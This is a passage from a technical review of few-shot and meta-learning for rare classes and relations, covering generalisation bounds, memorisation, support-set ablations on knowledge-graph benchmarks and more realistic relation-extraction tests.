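None of these guarantees covers a rare class unless it could have come from the same distribution as the training classes. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (2020) calls this a key assumption of the standard formulation and analyses what happens without it. Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derived a bound for the same situation, starting with supervised tasks. It has two terms that more data can reduce and one that it cannot:

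$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D(\tau \,\|\, \mu)}$$

$D(\tau\,\|\,\mu)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training data $\tau$ and the test data $\mu$, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. For losses between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ can be 1/2, so a divergence of 0.02 allows an extra loss of 0.1, and a divergence of 2 makes the bound uninformative. If frequent classes differ from rare ones, collecting more frequent classes of the same kind does not change this term.

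The divergence is a crude measure, however. It becomes infinite if the training data include anything that the test data never contain, so a model trained on moths and telephones but tested only on moths gets no guarantee, even if the telephones did no harm. Liu therefore also analysed training on a broad set of tasks and testing on a narrow part of it. In that analysis, adding tasks weakly related to the target tasks brings limited benefit and can even weaken the guarantee, though actual accuracy need not fall.

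Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021) proved a similar result for MAML in *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*. When a training task comes back at test time, the bound on the extra error is inversely proportional to the number of tasks times the number of examples per task. For an unseen task, the bound also depends on the total variation distance between its data and the training data, which ranges from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The proof requires strongly convex losses, which are shaped like a single bowl, as in the one-weight MAML example above. Deep networks' losses do not have that shape.

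Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, use a more intuitive relation to interpret their measurements of how the training domain affects few-shot accuracy:

$$R_{\text{target}} \lesssim R_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{disc} + \lambda$$

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues borrow an error bound from domain adaptation, the study of models that are trained on one dataset and applied to another. Under this bound, the error on target tasks is at most roughly the error on source tasks, plus half the discrepancy between the two domains as the network represents them, plus a term $\lambda$ for the error that even the best predictor would make across both. They note that the classical bounds were not formulated for few-shot episodes with new classes, so the bound helps sort the causes of error in few-shot tasks but is not proved for them.

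A network trained on other gulls may have learned to ignore leg colour, the only feature that separates the two rare gulls. Its source error is low, and the discrepancy is also low because the new pictures look like the other gull pictures and fall among them. Only $\lambda$ is large, and nobody can estimate it without labelled examples of the rare species. A small distance between head and tail therefore does not guarantee that transfer will work.

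### Sampling by class or by example

Even within one collection, $p(T)$ depends on how the training program picks classes. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?*, give a formula from ordinary long-tailed training that works equally well for episodes. If class $k$ has $n_k$ examples, the program picks it with probability

$$p_k = \frac{n_k^q}{\sum_j n_j^q}$$

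Training draws classes in proportion to their number of examples when $q = 1$ and equally often when $q = 0$. For three classes with 900, 90 and 10 examples, the smallest gets 1% of the draws at $q = 1$, 7% at $q = 0.5$ and 33% at $q = 0$. Choosing $q$ for training is similar to choosing between micro and macro averaging for evaluation.

Sampling by example instead of by task changes the starting point the learner ends up with. In the one-weight MAML example, the tasks with best values 2 and 6 counted equally, so the best starting point was 4. If the first task has nine times as many examples and the program samples by example, the best starting point moves to 2.4. One inner step then brings the weight within 0.2 of the frequent task's best value but leaves it 1.8 from the rare one's. Neither way of sampling prepares the learner for a task unlike both of its training tasks. For the new task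 at 20, one step ends 8.8 short from the start at 2.4 and 8 short from the start at 4.

Equal sampling also leaves out the rarest classes. A species with four photographs cannot supply a 5-shot episode, let alone the queries, so only classes large enough to use are sampled equally. Drawing a small class more often only repeats the same few pictures. *Feature Space Augmentation for Long-Tailed Data* (Chu, Bian and colleagues, 2020) separates imbalance, which reweighting can largely correct, from missing coverage, where there are too few examples to show what the class looks like.

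Shi and colleagues found that balanced sampling can either raise or lower accuracy on the smallest classes in ordinary training. It raised accuracy from 0% to 77.7% on a long-tailed set of handwritten digits, but lowered it from 8.8% to 6.2% on CIFAR100-LT, a set of small colour photographs. They attribute the drop to irrelevant backgrounds, which the network comes to associate with a class when it sees the same few pictures repeatedly. When they coloured the digits, giving each small class a single colour and the large classes many, balanced sampling did worse than ordinary sampling on the digits too.

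### The memorisation problem

A low training loss does not show that a model uses its support examples. In *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) pointed out that if one function solves every training task, a meta-learner can store that function and ignore the support sets. They call this complete memorisation and define it as zero mutual information between the prediction and the support set, given the query and the weights, so changing the support set never changes the prediction.

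In an invented example, each task is a bird species, and the model has to predict a bird's weight from its photograph, given the photograph and weight of one other bird of the same species. The training species average 100, 300 and 500 grams, with a standard deviation of 10 grams within each species.

- A model that recognises the species and recalls its average has an expected squared error of $10^2 = 100$. It never looks at the support bird.
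- A model that simply repeats the weight of the support bird has an expected squared error of $10^2 + 10^2 = 200$, because both birds vary.

Meta-training selects the first model, which memorises. If a new species looks like the 500-gram one but averages 900 grams, the memorising model predicts 500 and has an expected squared error of $400^2 + 100 = 160{,}100$, while the other model's error is still 200. But if the new species averages 505 grams, the memorising model's error is only 125, lower than the other model's 200. Memorisation is therefore harmless, or even helpful, for a rare class that is close to a frequent one in weight as well as appearance.

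*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) calls tasks mutually exclusive if no single model can solve them all at once. Few-shot image classification tasks have this property because the labels are shuffled between episodes. Yin and colleagues removed the shuffling on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, by giving each training character a permanent label from 1 to 20. With one example of each new character, MAML's accuracy was 7.8%, compared with 5% for guessing.

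Their remedy assumes that a model which stores the answers to all its training tasks must hold more information in its weights than one which infers them from the support set. They added noise to the weights that MAML does not adapt to each task and penalised the information in those weights. Accuracy rose to 83.3%. On miniImageNet with fixed labels, it rose from 26.3% to 43.6%, though simple nearest-neighbour matching reached 41.1%. Ordinary regularisation is much less effective. When another meta-learner was tested on predicting the orientation of unfamiliar objects, weight decay lowered its squared error from 8.48 to 6.86, while the information penalty lowered it to 2.89.

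Shuffling labels rules out complete memorisation, but a network can still depend on features that suit only the training classes. In knowledge graphs even complete memorisation is possible, because the answers are real entities and cannot be shuffled. Jambor and colleagues tested for this by withholding the example triples.

### What K examples can reveal

Even if a model uses its support set fully, the examples may not contain the information it needs. For example, the relation "located in" is transitive, so if a village is in a district and the district is in a country, then the village is in the country. A support set shows this pattern only if it includes all three linked facts. One or two examples can never do so, and a larger random sample seldom does.

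To test for transitivity, Jambor and colleagues built artificial relations from separate groups of three linked facts. Ten such groups with no entities in common contain 30 facts, from which five can be drawn in 142,506 ways. If a sample includes one particular group, its other two facts can be chosen from the remaining 27 in 351 ways. Across the ten groups, 3,510 samples include a complete group, so a random sample has about a 2.5% chance of including one.

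Real transitive relations can be denser, because one fact may belong to many linked groups. The table compares the artificial case with nested places, such as villages in districts, where every smaller place is located in every larger one.

| Relation | Facts | Chance with K = 3 | Chance with K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 separate groups | 30 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 100 separate groups | 300 | 0.002% | 0.02% |
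| 5 nested places | 10 | 8.3% | 71% |
| 25 nested places | 300 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Five examples work well for a relation with only ten facts, because they cover half of them. For relations with 300 facts, well within the range that NELL-One and Wiki-One use, five are almost never enough. Even a complete group of three facts would only suggest that a relation is transitive, since the same pattern can occur in relations that aren't.

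A model could still treat the new relation correctly if it had learned, from frequent relations, that links between places are usually transitive. It would then use the examples to pick out a familiar pattern. So for some properties of a relation, a model can succeed with so few examples only by reusing patterns, and this works only if the pattern also holds for the rare relation.

### What head and tail have to share

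Transfer from frequent to rare classes is justified if they share some structure that a model can learn from the frequent ones. Chu and colleagues describe two versions of this assumption in earlier work. In one, each class has its own average but all classes have the same variance, so a model can learn from common birds how much pictures of one species vary and apply that to a rare species with a single photograph. In the other, a classifier's parameters for each class change in a similar way as that class gains examples, so a network can learn from frequent classes to predict what a rare class's parameters would be with more data.

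Both assumptions may be false. If males and females look different in a rare species but not in the common ones, the borrowed variance is too small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in common species and 3 in the rare one. The range within two units of the average then covers about 95% of a common species but only about half of the rare one. Predicting parameters would go wrong for a similar reason, because the first picture of a female could shift them in a way not seen in any common species. Chu and colleagues make a narrower assumption. They transfer only features that are not specific to a class, and take them from the classes that the network most often confuses with the rare one.

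Networks can also fail to apply what they learn from frequent classes to rare ones, even when it holds for both. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) tested this on long-tailed datasets of handwritten Japanese characters. Each dataset applied one kind of variation to every class, either random rotation, a change of background brightness, or thicker and thinner strokes. The largest class had 4,828 images and the smallest had five. The smaller the class, the more the network's predictions changed under rotation, although the network could have learned from the large classes that rotation is irrelevant. The results for background brightness and stroke thickness were the same. Balanced sampling reduced the problem but did not remove it.

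These were ordinary classifiers, so the result does not show what a meta-learner would do. But the information was available in the frequent classes. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate image generator on the whole dataset without class labels, and it learned to vary background and stroke thickness realistically even for characters from the smallest class. They did not try this with rotation because they knew of no work in which such a generator had learned it.

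## Experiments that take the examples away

If a model scores nearly as well without its support examples, most of its score came from other sources, such as what the model had already learned about the entities or hints in the test itself. For a fair comparison, researchers usually need to train the version without examples from scratch.

Jambor and colleagues ran such a comparison on knowledge graphs. They removed the use of the examples from MetaR, an early meta-learning method, in two stages.

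### MetaR

In *Meta Relational Learning for Few-Shot Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) build MetaR on TransE, an embedding model that treats a relation as a displacement in space. For a true triple, the head entity's embedding $h$ plus the relation's embedding $r$ should be close to the tail entity's embedding $t$. MetaR computes $r$ from the support set.

A small neural network $g$ takes the two embeddings of each support pair and produces a vector, and MetaR averages the results over the $K$ pairs:

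$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(h_i, t_i)$$

MetaR then checks how well this vector fits the examples. It pairs each true tail entity $t_i$ with a false one $t_i'$, computes a loss, and moves $r$ one step downhill:

$$L_S = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \max\left(0,\; \gamma + \|h_i + r - t_i\| - \|h_i + r - t_i'\|\right), \qquad r' = r - \beta \nabla_r L_S$$

To answer a query with head entity $h_q$, it ranks the candidates $t$ by the distance $\|h_q + r' - t\|$, nearest first. The gradient step resembles MAML's inner loop but changes only the relation vector. The query loss trains the network and the entity embeddings.

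Suppose, with invented numbers, that Paris is at (0, 0), France at (2, 1) and Peru at (3, 0), and that the network outputs $r = (2, 0)$ for "capital of". Paris plus $r$ is then at a distance of 1 from both France and Peru. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gradient step moves $r$ to (1.5, 0.5), so Paris plus $r$ is now 0.71 from France and 1.58 from Peru. If Nairobi is at (0, 4) and Kenya at (2, 5), Nairobi plus the new $r$ is 0.71 from Kenya and 3.54 from France, so MetaR ranks Kenya first.

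### The same model without its examples

Jambor and colleagues first removed the network $g$. Their SharedEmbed model starts every relation from the same learned vector, so the examples affect the answer only through the gradient step. ZeroShot removes that step too and keeps the shared vector unchanged for all relations, so it uses no examples of the new relation.

ZeroShot can still answer some queries. In the invented example, a shared vector of (1, 1) would move Nairobi to (1, 5), which is 1 from Kenya and more than 4 from France, because Kenya is close to Nairobi in the embedding space. But ZeroShot cannot tell relations apart, so given Kenya and a list of countries, it produces the same ranking for "shares a border with" as for "gained independence from".

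The table gives the MRR of each model. R-GCN is a version of MetaR that builds its entity embeddings from the surrounding graph.

| Model | NELL-One, 1 example | NELL-One, 5 examples | Wiki-One, 1 example | Wiki-One, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaR | 0.294 | 0.323 | 0.325 | 0.326 |
| SharedEmbed | 0.276 | 0.311 | 0.290 | 0.311 |
| ZeroShot | 0.199 | 0.219 | 0.279 | 0.289 |
| R-GCN | 0.216 | 0.267 | 0.126 | 0.137 |

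In the one-example test, ZeroShot scores about 68% as high as MetaR on NELL-One and about 86% as high on Wiki-One. MetaR gains the remaining 0.095 and 0.046 by using the examples. On NELL-One, the gradient step alone accounts for most of this gain, since SharedEmbed reaches 0.276, but on Wiki-One it accounts for only about a quarter.

With no examples, ZeroShot scored 0.199 on NELL-One and 0.279 on Wiki-One, higher than the 0.188 and 0.222 that GMatching's best variants scored with one example. The two models were trained differently, so the example may still help GMatching, but a few-shot score of that size is not evidence that a model has learned from its examples.

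The five-example results are more awkward for MetaR. ZeroShot's score on NELL-One rises by 0.020 between the one-example and five-example columns, although it uses no examples in either. Something else must differ between the runs, perhaps the random starting weights or the queries left for testing. MetaR's score rises by 0.029, only 0.009 more, so at most a small part of its gain is clearly due to the four extra examples. On Wiki-One, MetaR gains 0.001 and ZeroShot gains 0.010.

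The candidate lists gave ZeroShot one hint about each relation, because they contained only entities of the right type. Testing against all entities would probably have lowered ZeroShot's score more than MetaR's.

Chen and colleagues had run a similar experiment on their own method, MetaR, and reached the opposite conclusion. On NELL-One with one example, MetaR's Hits@10 was 40.1%. It fell to 34.1% without the gradient step and to 5.2% without any information about the relation, and they concluded that such a model hardly works. But they had not trained a model for the last condition. They copied the 5.2% from Xiong and colleagues' results for TransE, which learns a separate vector for each relation and had one triple to learn the new relation from. ZeroShot, which was trained to work without examples, reached 34.2%. The copied figure may also be wrong, since *MoEMeta* (Wu and Yin, 2025)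 lists 22.6% for TransE on the same test.

ZeroShot's result shows how much of the score a model can get without examples, but MetaR might use examples to get the same points. A more direct test would give a trained MetaR the examples of a different relation and count how many of its answers change. If the model had completely memorised its tasks, none would change.

Later papers could easily report a model like ZeroShot, but few do. Wu and Yin compare their method, MoEMeta, with twelve others, all of which receive examples. MoEMeta computes the relation vector with a set of small networks shared between relations and then adjusts it to each task. With one example, it scores 0.322 on NELL-One and 0.325 on Wiki-One. The Wiki-One score matches what Jambor and colleagues got from MetaR four years earlier, and ZeroShot's 0.279 is 86% of it. When Wu and Yin removed the adjustment, the NELL-One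 score fell only to 0.301, but this version still computed its relation vector from the example, so the result doesn't show how much the example contributes.

### Artificial relations and well-known entities

To find out what information the models were using, Jambor and colleagues tested them on three kinds of artificial relations. For symmetric relations, they drew random pairs of entities and added a fact in each direction. For transitive relations, they used groups of three linked facts. For community relations, they divided the graph into communities of closely connected entities and linked random pairs within a community. The models consistently did better on community relations than on the other two.

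This fits the idea that MetaR and its variants mostly use an entity's rough position in the graph. But the logical relations were nearly impossible for any method to predict. In a symmetric relation between random entities, the only clue to the answer is the same fact in reverse. With 300 facts and five random examples, the reverse of a given query is among the examples about 1.7% of the time. For a transitive relation, the chance of seeing the facts that the query needs is even smaller. The community relations don't have this problem, because knowing an entity's position rules out most candidates. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the limits of five random examples than of how MetaR would perform with a well-chosen set.

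Jambor and colleagues suggest choosing the support set more carefully for this reason. If it contains "Liz is a friend of Rob", "Rob is a friend of Liz" and "Barbara is a friend of Peter", a model has some grounds for answering that Peter is a friend of Barbara. Giving the model more of the graph was not enough by itself. R-GCN, which combines information from entities up to two steps away, barely beat ZeroShot on NELL-One with one example and did much worse on Wiki-One. (The Connection Subgraph Reasoner, a later method, looks for patterns of facts that the examples share.)

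On NELL-One, the researchers also found a strong correlation between each model's MRR and how often the support entities occurred in the training graph. They take this to mean that a model relies less on the examples when it already knows a lot about the entities. But examples about well-known entities may instead be better examples, because those entities have more accurate embeddings. Either explanation suggests that models will do worse on rare relations if these tend to involve obscure entities.

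Wiki-One showed no strong correlation. Jambor and colleagues suspect that its hubs are responsible, but they did not test this. Half of Wiki-One's entities have at most one connection, while the largest hub has 227,390 and is linked to 4.69% of the graph. An entity like that occurs very often, but its embedding may be too noisy to help.

### Stopping image models from adapting

In image classification, Raghu and colleagues kept the labelled examples but removed MAML's adaptation. They first found that accuracy on miniImageNet hardly changed when only the final layer could adapt at test time, and then tried two simpler methods.

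ANIL ("almost no inner loop") adapts only the final layer, in both training and testing. On miniImageNet it reached 46.7% with one example per class and 61.5% with five, against 46.9% and 63.1% for MAML. On 20-way tests with Omniglot's handwritten characters, it reached 96.2% with one example, against MAML's 93.7%. NIL ("no inner loop") discards the final layer after training. It compares each query's features with those of the support images and weights the images' labels by similarity. It reached 48.0% and 62.2% on miniImageNet without changing any weights at test time.

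An untrained network with random weights, used in the same way as NIL, reached 32.9% and 43.2%, so much of NIL's accuracy came from the features learned in meta-training. Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer's output before and after MAML's inner loop, using a measure on which 1 means identical. The earlier layers scored above 0.9, while the last layer scored below 0.5. This pattern was already present a third of the way through training.

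Like a prototypical network, NIL still depends entirely on the labelled support images, so its results do not show that MAML could work without examples.

Later work found that the result depends on the method and the test. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) compared MAML and ANIL with BOIL, which adapts everything except the final layer. The table shows accuracy in 5-way tests with five examples per class. Cars is a dataset of car models, many of which look alike.

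| Meta-training data | Test data | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | miniImageNet | 61.8% | 63.0% | 66.5% |
| Cars | Cars | 53.2% | 62.0% | 75.2% |
| miniImageNet | Cars | 44.6% | 46.6% | 50.6% |
| Cars | miniImageNet | 30.6% | 35.4% | 44.5% |

BOIL's advantage over MAML is nearly three times as large when a model trained on cars is tested on miniImageNet's everyday objects as when it is trained and tested on miniImageNet. The advantage is larger still when the model is trained and tested on cars, so unfamiliar pictures cannot fully explain it. Telling similar classes apart may also require new features, as with the two gulls that differ only in leg colour. Oh and colleagues say their settings suited BOIL better than the other two methods, but they report that BOIL also outperforms them when each method has its best settings.

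BOIL freezes its final layer during adaptation, so it can learn which class is which only by changing its features. A large change in features is therefore partly a result of the design, and the accuracy figures are better evidence that changing the features helps.

Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, tested MAML unchanged on new tasks. Each task was to imitate a randomly generated neural network from a few of its inputs and outputs. The networks differed mainly in their lower layers, so a fixed set of features could not suit them all. On a scale where 0 means no change, MAML's features had changed by about 0.1 on miniImageNet, but they changed by 0.36 on average on 200 of the artificial tasks. Whether MAML reuses its features can therefore depend on the benchmark.

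Models that had overfitted to their 200 training tasks still changed their features a lot when adapting to new tasks, so changing features did not guarantee success. The overfitting disappeared when Miranda and colleagues drew an unlimited number of tasks, but they also used sine curves instead of random networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of tasks.

### Text in place of graph structure

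If much of a few-shot score comes from information the model already has about entities, better information about them should raise the score. In *Challenging the Assumption of Structure-based embeddings in Few- and Zero-shot Knowledge Graph*, Cornell, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced embeddings learned from the graph with embeddings of short texts. For a Wikidata entity, the text was its name, a brief description and its type, such as "Antonia Juhasz", "American journalist" and "human".

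The gain was largest for relations with no example triples, where the model had only a description of the relation. On a Wikidata benchmark of such relations, the best MRR was 0.211 with graph embeddings and 0.437 with text embeddings. On the corresponding NELL benchmark, where entities have a name and a type but no description, the best score rose only from 0.252 to 0.277.

With five examples per relation, text helped much less. The MRR rose from 0.313 to 0.357 on Wiki-One and from 0.301 to 0.328 on NELL-One. The NELL-One gain came from a version without the relation descriptions. The version with all the texts scored 0.291, slightly worse than the best graph embeddings.

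Entity names mattered most. Removing them lowered the score on Wiki-One from 0.363 to 0.305 in a separate set of runs. Names help because the text models were pretrained on a large amount of text, including Wikipedia, whose subject matter overlaps heavily with Wikidata's. Cornell and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as the whole point of using text. They are right if the goal is to complete a catalogue. But pretraining makes the scores harder to interpret as evidence about rare relations, because a relation with few triples in Wikidata may be described in thousands of the Wikipedia sentences the model was trained on.

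### A baseline without prior training

The opposite experiment keeps the available facts and removes everything the model learned elsewhere. Meilicke, Gemulla and colleagues did this in *A Simple Baseline for Inductive Knowledge Base Completion* (2026) for ULTRA, a model that completes knowledge graphs it has never seen. ULTRA cannot store embeddings for particular entities or relations, because a new graph may share none of them with the training graphs. It first builds a small graph of how the relations connect to one another, which a pretrained neural network uses to compute a representation of each relation. A second pretrained network then uses the new graph itself to rank the answers.

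The baseline has no pretrained part. It counts simple regularities in the new graph and turns them into rules, each of which uses at most one fact about the entity in question. A rule's confidence is the share of its predictions that are correct. In one graph, for example, 66.2% of all recorded professions were "actor", 26.3% of the people with a certain visual-effects award were makeup artists, and 66.6% of friendships were recorded in both directions. To answer a query, the baseline scores each candidate by the most confident rule that applies.

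Across 27 test graphs, the baseline's MRR averages 0.429, and ULTRA's averages 0.435 without training on the graph being tested. The baseline scores higher on 10 of the 27. On the 13 graphs where relations as well as entities can be new, ULTRA averages 0.352 to the baseline's 0.329 and scores higher on 10, so pretraining may be helping there, but not much.

Meilicke and colleagues blame the way researchers made the test graphs. Researchers cut these graphs out of larger ones so that training and test would share no entities, and this left some answers far too common. In the full version of one graph, 20.7% of recorded professions are "actor". In the piece that the 66.2% comes from, a model that ranks professions by frequency alone gets an MRR of 0.848, compared with 0.432 on the full graph. High scores on such tests do not establish that a model has transferred knowledge about relations from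 one graph to another.

Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024), in *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, had found another shortcut in benchmarks of this kind. They scored candidates with personalised PageRank, which measures how often a random walk that keeps returning to the query entity visits each candidate. This method ignores relation types, yet on average its Hits@10 was only 25–29% below that of the best trained methods. It scored this well because cutting up the graph to make the benchmarks had left wrong answers much further from the query entity than right ones.

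When Shomer and colleagues divided the graphs along their natural boundaries instead, the shortcut became much weaker. On these new tests, ULTRA clearly beat the other methods when relations were new, again without training on the graph. This is better evidence of transfer than the older benchmarks gave. A comparison with the counting rules would strengthen it, but those rules came two years later and were tested only on the older graphs.

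These experiments test unseen graphs rather than rare relations. A new graph can contain relations with thousands of facts, and the counting rules work best on such relations. For a relation with a single known triple, the rule based on the most common answer would just repeat that triple's tail entity. The warning about benchmarks also applies to rare relations, since common answers could inflate scores on NELL-One too.

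### An easy benchmark or a weak method

A method that scores well without examples may be failing to use them when they are present, or using them may barely improve scores on that benchmark. The experiment alone cannot show which is true, because if a test can be solved without the support set, even a perfect learner will score no better than a model that ignores it.

Huang, Larochelle and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Are Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks too Simple?*, measured how much room different image benchmarks leave. They trained a prototypical network as usual but hid the labels of the support pictures at test time. Their method sorted the pictures into groups by similarity, knowing only how many classes there were and that all were the same size, and assigned each query to a group. The true labels came back only to decide which group counted as which class. In 5-way tests with five pictures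 per class, the results were:

| Meta-training data | Test data | With labels | Labels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | Omniglot | 99.7% | 99.1% |
| miniImageNet | miniImageNet | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| miniImageNet | Birds | 61.4% | 44.6% |

On Omniglot, labels can add at most 0.9 percentage points, so a small difference there is almost no evidence about whether a method can learn from them. Labels matter most when a model trained on everyday objects is tested on bird species, because the similarities it learned in training are then a poorer guide to which pictures belong together.

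Wiki-One is a different case. ZeroShot gets most of MetaR's score, but that score is only 0.325 out of a possible 1, which leaves plenty of room for a method that uses its examples better. Either MetaR fails to use information in the examples, or one to five random triples do not contain enough information to answer the remaining queries.

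## Experiments that make the test more realistic

Researchers also check whether few-shot methods cope with rare classes by taking a model that does well on a standard benchmark and testing it under conditions closer to those of a real catalogue. For example, they let class sizes vary as they do naturally, or include queries that belong to no known class. If the model's skill is general, its score should stay about as high.

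However, a fall in the score is hard to interpret, because a realistic test usually differs from the old one in several ways, and only some of them relate to rarity.

### FewRel

FewRel is a popular few-shot benchmark for relations in text. It has 100 relations, each with 700 Wikipedia sentences that a program labelled using Wikidata and people then checked. Researchers train on 64 relations, validate on 16 and test on 20. In the first version, every query expressed one of the relations in its episode. With five relations and one example of each, the best model reached 93.9% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for people.

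Sabo, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification*, argued that nobody would use a classifier under these conditions. In ordinary text some relations are much rarer than others, and most pairs of entities have none of the relations the user wants. In one of their example sentences, the magazine Wired reports that Satya Nadella has taken over as managing director of Microsoft. The sentence expresses the relation "works for" between Nadella and Microsoft, but no relation of interest between Nadella and Wired.

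A second version, FewRel 2.0, added queries whose right answer is "none of the above", and the best accuracy fell to about 80%. But in the test, these queries always expressed one of the 15 relations outside the episode's five, so the model was never tested on a sentence that mentions two names without expressing any relation between them.

### Few-Shot TACRED

Sabo and colleagues built a harder test from TACRED, a collection of news sentences in which people had labelled 41 relations and marked all other pairs of entities as having no relation. They assigned 25 of the relations to training, 6 to validation and 10 to the test. In each part of the data, they labelled a sentence "none of the above" if its relation belonged to another part.

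To make an episode, Sabo and colleagues drew five of the ten test relations, and one or five examples of each, as the support set. They then drew the query at random from all the remaining test items, so the queries kept the label frequencies of the original news text. For 97.5% of the queries, the right answer was "none of the above". A model that always gave this answer would be 97.5% accurate, so they reported micro F1 over the wanted relations instead.

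They compared four models built on BERT, a pretrained language model. Three are prototypical networks that differ in how they recognise "none of the above". The simplest gives that answer when even the best-matching prototype falls short of a fixed similarity threshold. One threshold for all classes works well only if the classes are about equally compact. The second model learns a point in the embedding space that stands for "none of the above" and chooses it when it matches the query better than any prototype does. MNAV, the third, learns 20 such points. The fourth model, Sentence-Pair, passes the query and a support sentence through BERT together and scores how well they match. The table shows micro F1 in 5-way episodes. (Sentence-Pair needed too much memory for the last test.)

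| Model | FewRel 2.0, 1 example | FewRel 2.0, 5 examples | Few-Shot TACRED, 1 example | Few-Shot TACRED, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 73.3 | 78.9 | 6.9 | 13.6 |
| One learned point | 75.0 | 79.2 | 8.4 | 18.4 |
| MNAV | 75.2 | 80.1 | 12.4 | 30.0 |
| Sentence-Pair | 71.9 | 75.4 | 10.2 | – |

With five examples, the best score falls from 80.1 on FewRel 2.0 to 30.0 on Few-Shot TACRED. The differences between models change too. MNAV beats the threshold model by about one point on FewRel 2.0 but scores more than twice as high as that model on Few-Shot TACRED. Sentence-Pair is last on FewRel 2.0 but second on Few-Shot TACRED with one example.

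### How much of the fall comes from negatives

Raising the share of negative queries can lower F1 even if the model recognises relations as well as before. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of the queries that express a wanted relation and wrongly assigns a relation to 10% of those that do not. If half of 1,000 queries are negative, it identifies 400 relations correctly, raises 50 false alarms and misses 100 relations. Its F1 is 2 × 400 / (2 × 400 + 50 + 100), or 84%. If 975 of the 1,000 queries are negative, the same model identifies 20 relations correctly, raises about 98 false alarms and misses 5 relations, and its F1 is 28%.

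Sabo and colleagues measured this effect on FewRel 2.0 by raising the share of negatives from 50% to 97.5% in both training and testing. MNAV's F1 fell by 33 points with one example and by 35 with five. Every FewRel relation has 700 sentences, so rarity cannot explain any of this drop. The drop accounts for about half of the gap between the two benchmarks with one example and about 70% with five.

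They also checked two other differences between FewRel and TACRED. Cutting FewRel's training data to the size of TACRED's lowered the score by 5 points with one example and 1.5 with five. FewRel also mostly uses named entities, whereas TACRED includes pronouns and common nouns. With five examples, F1 was 33.5 on TACRED restricted to named entities, compared with 18.7 on a sample of the same size with all entity types. With one example, F1 was slightly lower on the restricted set, 6.7 against 9.0, which they found hard to interpret.

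None of these checks varied how rare the test relations were. Few-Shot TACRED contains relations that differ in frequency, but micro F1 gives the most common ones the most weight, because rare relations supply very few queries even though they appear in the support set as often as any other. Using natural frequencies makes the score a better guide to how a classifier would perform on news text, but a less reliable one to how it handles each rare relation.

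In a further experiment that held the negatives constant, Sabo and colleagues trained MNAV on the ordinary training sentences of the ten test relations and then gave it the same 5-way 5-shot test. It scored 61.2, compared with 30.0 for the version trained on other relations. So the test is hard even for a model trained on the relations, and having to learn them from five examples lowers the score by another 31 points. This drop combines the effects of the relations being new to the model and having few labels, which the experiment does not separate.

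### Similar relations and entity types

FewRel episodes are also easy because five relations drawn at random from a varied list are usually very different from one another. In *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2020) chose five relations with similar meanings instead, and accuracy dropped sharply. It also dropped as they put more relations in each episode. They suspect that few-shot models pick up simple textual cues that separate dissimilar relations without capturing what the sentence means. Xu Han and Tianyu Gao had also led the work on the first and second versions of FewRel.

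One likely cue is the type of the two entities. If an episode contains "place of birth" and "founder of", a model can tell them apart because one links a person to a place and the other links a person to an organisation. Sabo and colleagues examined 50 cases in which MNAV wrongly chose a relation on Few-Shot TACRED, and in all 50 the query and the chosen example had the same pair of entity types. For instance, the model confused a person's city of death with their state of residence. It had evidently learned from the training relations to use entity types, which also helps with new relations, but it was poor at using one example to decide between relations of the same type.

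Entity names also carry a lot of information in ordinary relation classification. On the Wiki80 benchmark, Han and colleagues found that a BERT classifier reached 86.1% accuracy with the full sentence, 73.4% with the names hidden and 76.3% with only the names. Names could be less useful for relations between obscure entities, though this experiment did not test rare relations separately.

### Six methods on three collections

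Alam, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Realistic Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, applied the same kind of sampling to two more collections. NYT29 has New York Times sentences with 29 relations, and the other, from Wikipedia, has 352 Wikidata relations. The labels in both come from distant supervision, so some are wrong.

One of the six methods is a baseline that uses only entity types. It picks a support sentence with the same pair of types as the query, choosing at random if there are several, and answers "none of the above" if no sentence matches. Three other methods use rules. Hard-matching rules accept a query only if the grammatical path between its two entities matches the path in an example. Soft-matching rules fall back on a neural network when no rule matches exactly, and OdinSynth uses a neural network to write the rules. The table shows F1 in 5-way tests.

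| Method | TACRED, 1 example | TACRED, 5 examples | NYT29, 1 example | NYT29, 5 examples | Wikidata, 1 example | Wikidata, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity types only | 10.7 | 10.7 | 18.0 | 18.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Sentence-Pair | 11.1 | 18.4 | 12.4 | 22.3 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| MNAV | 10.9 | 27.7 | 29.0 | 21.1 | 9.7 | 19.8 |
| OdinSynth | 15.4 | 24.2 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 8.3 | 13.2 |
| Hard-matching rules | 5.6 | 17.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
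| Soft-matching rules | 24.8 | 34.6 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 5.1 | 12.5 |

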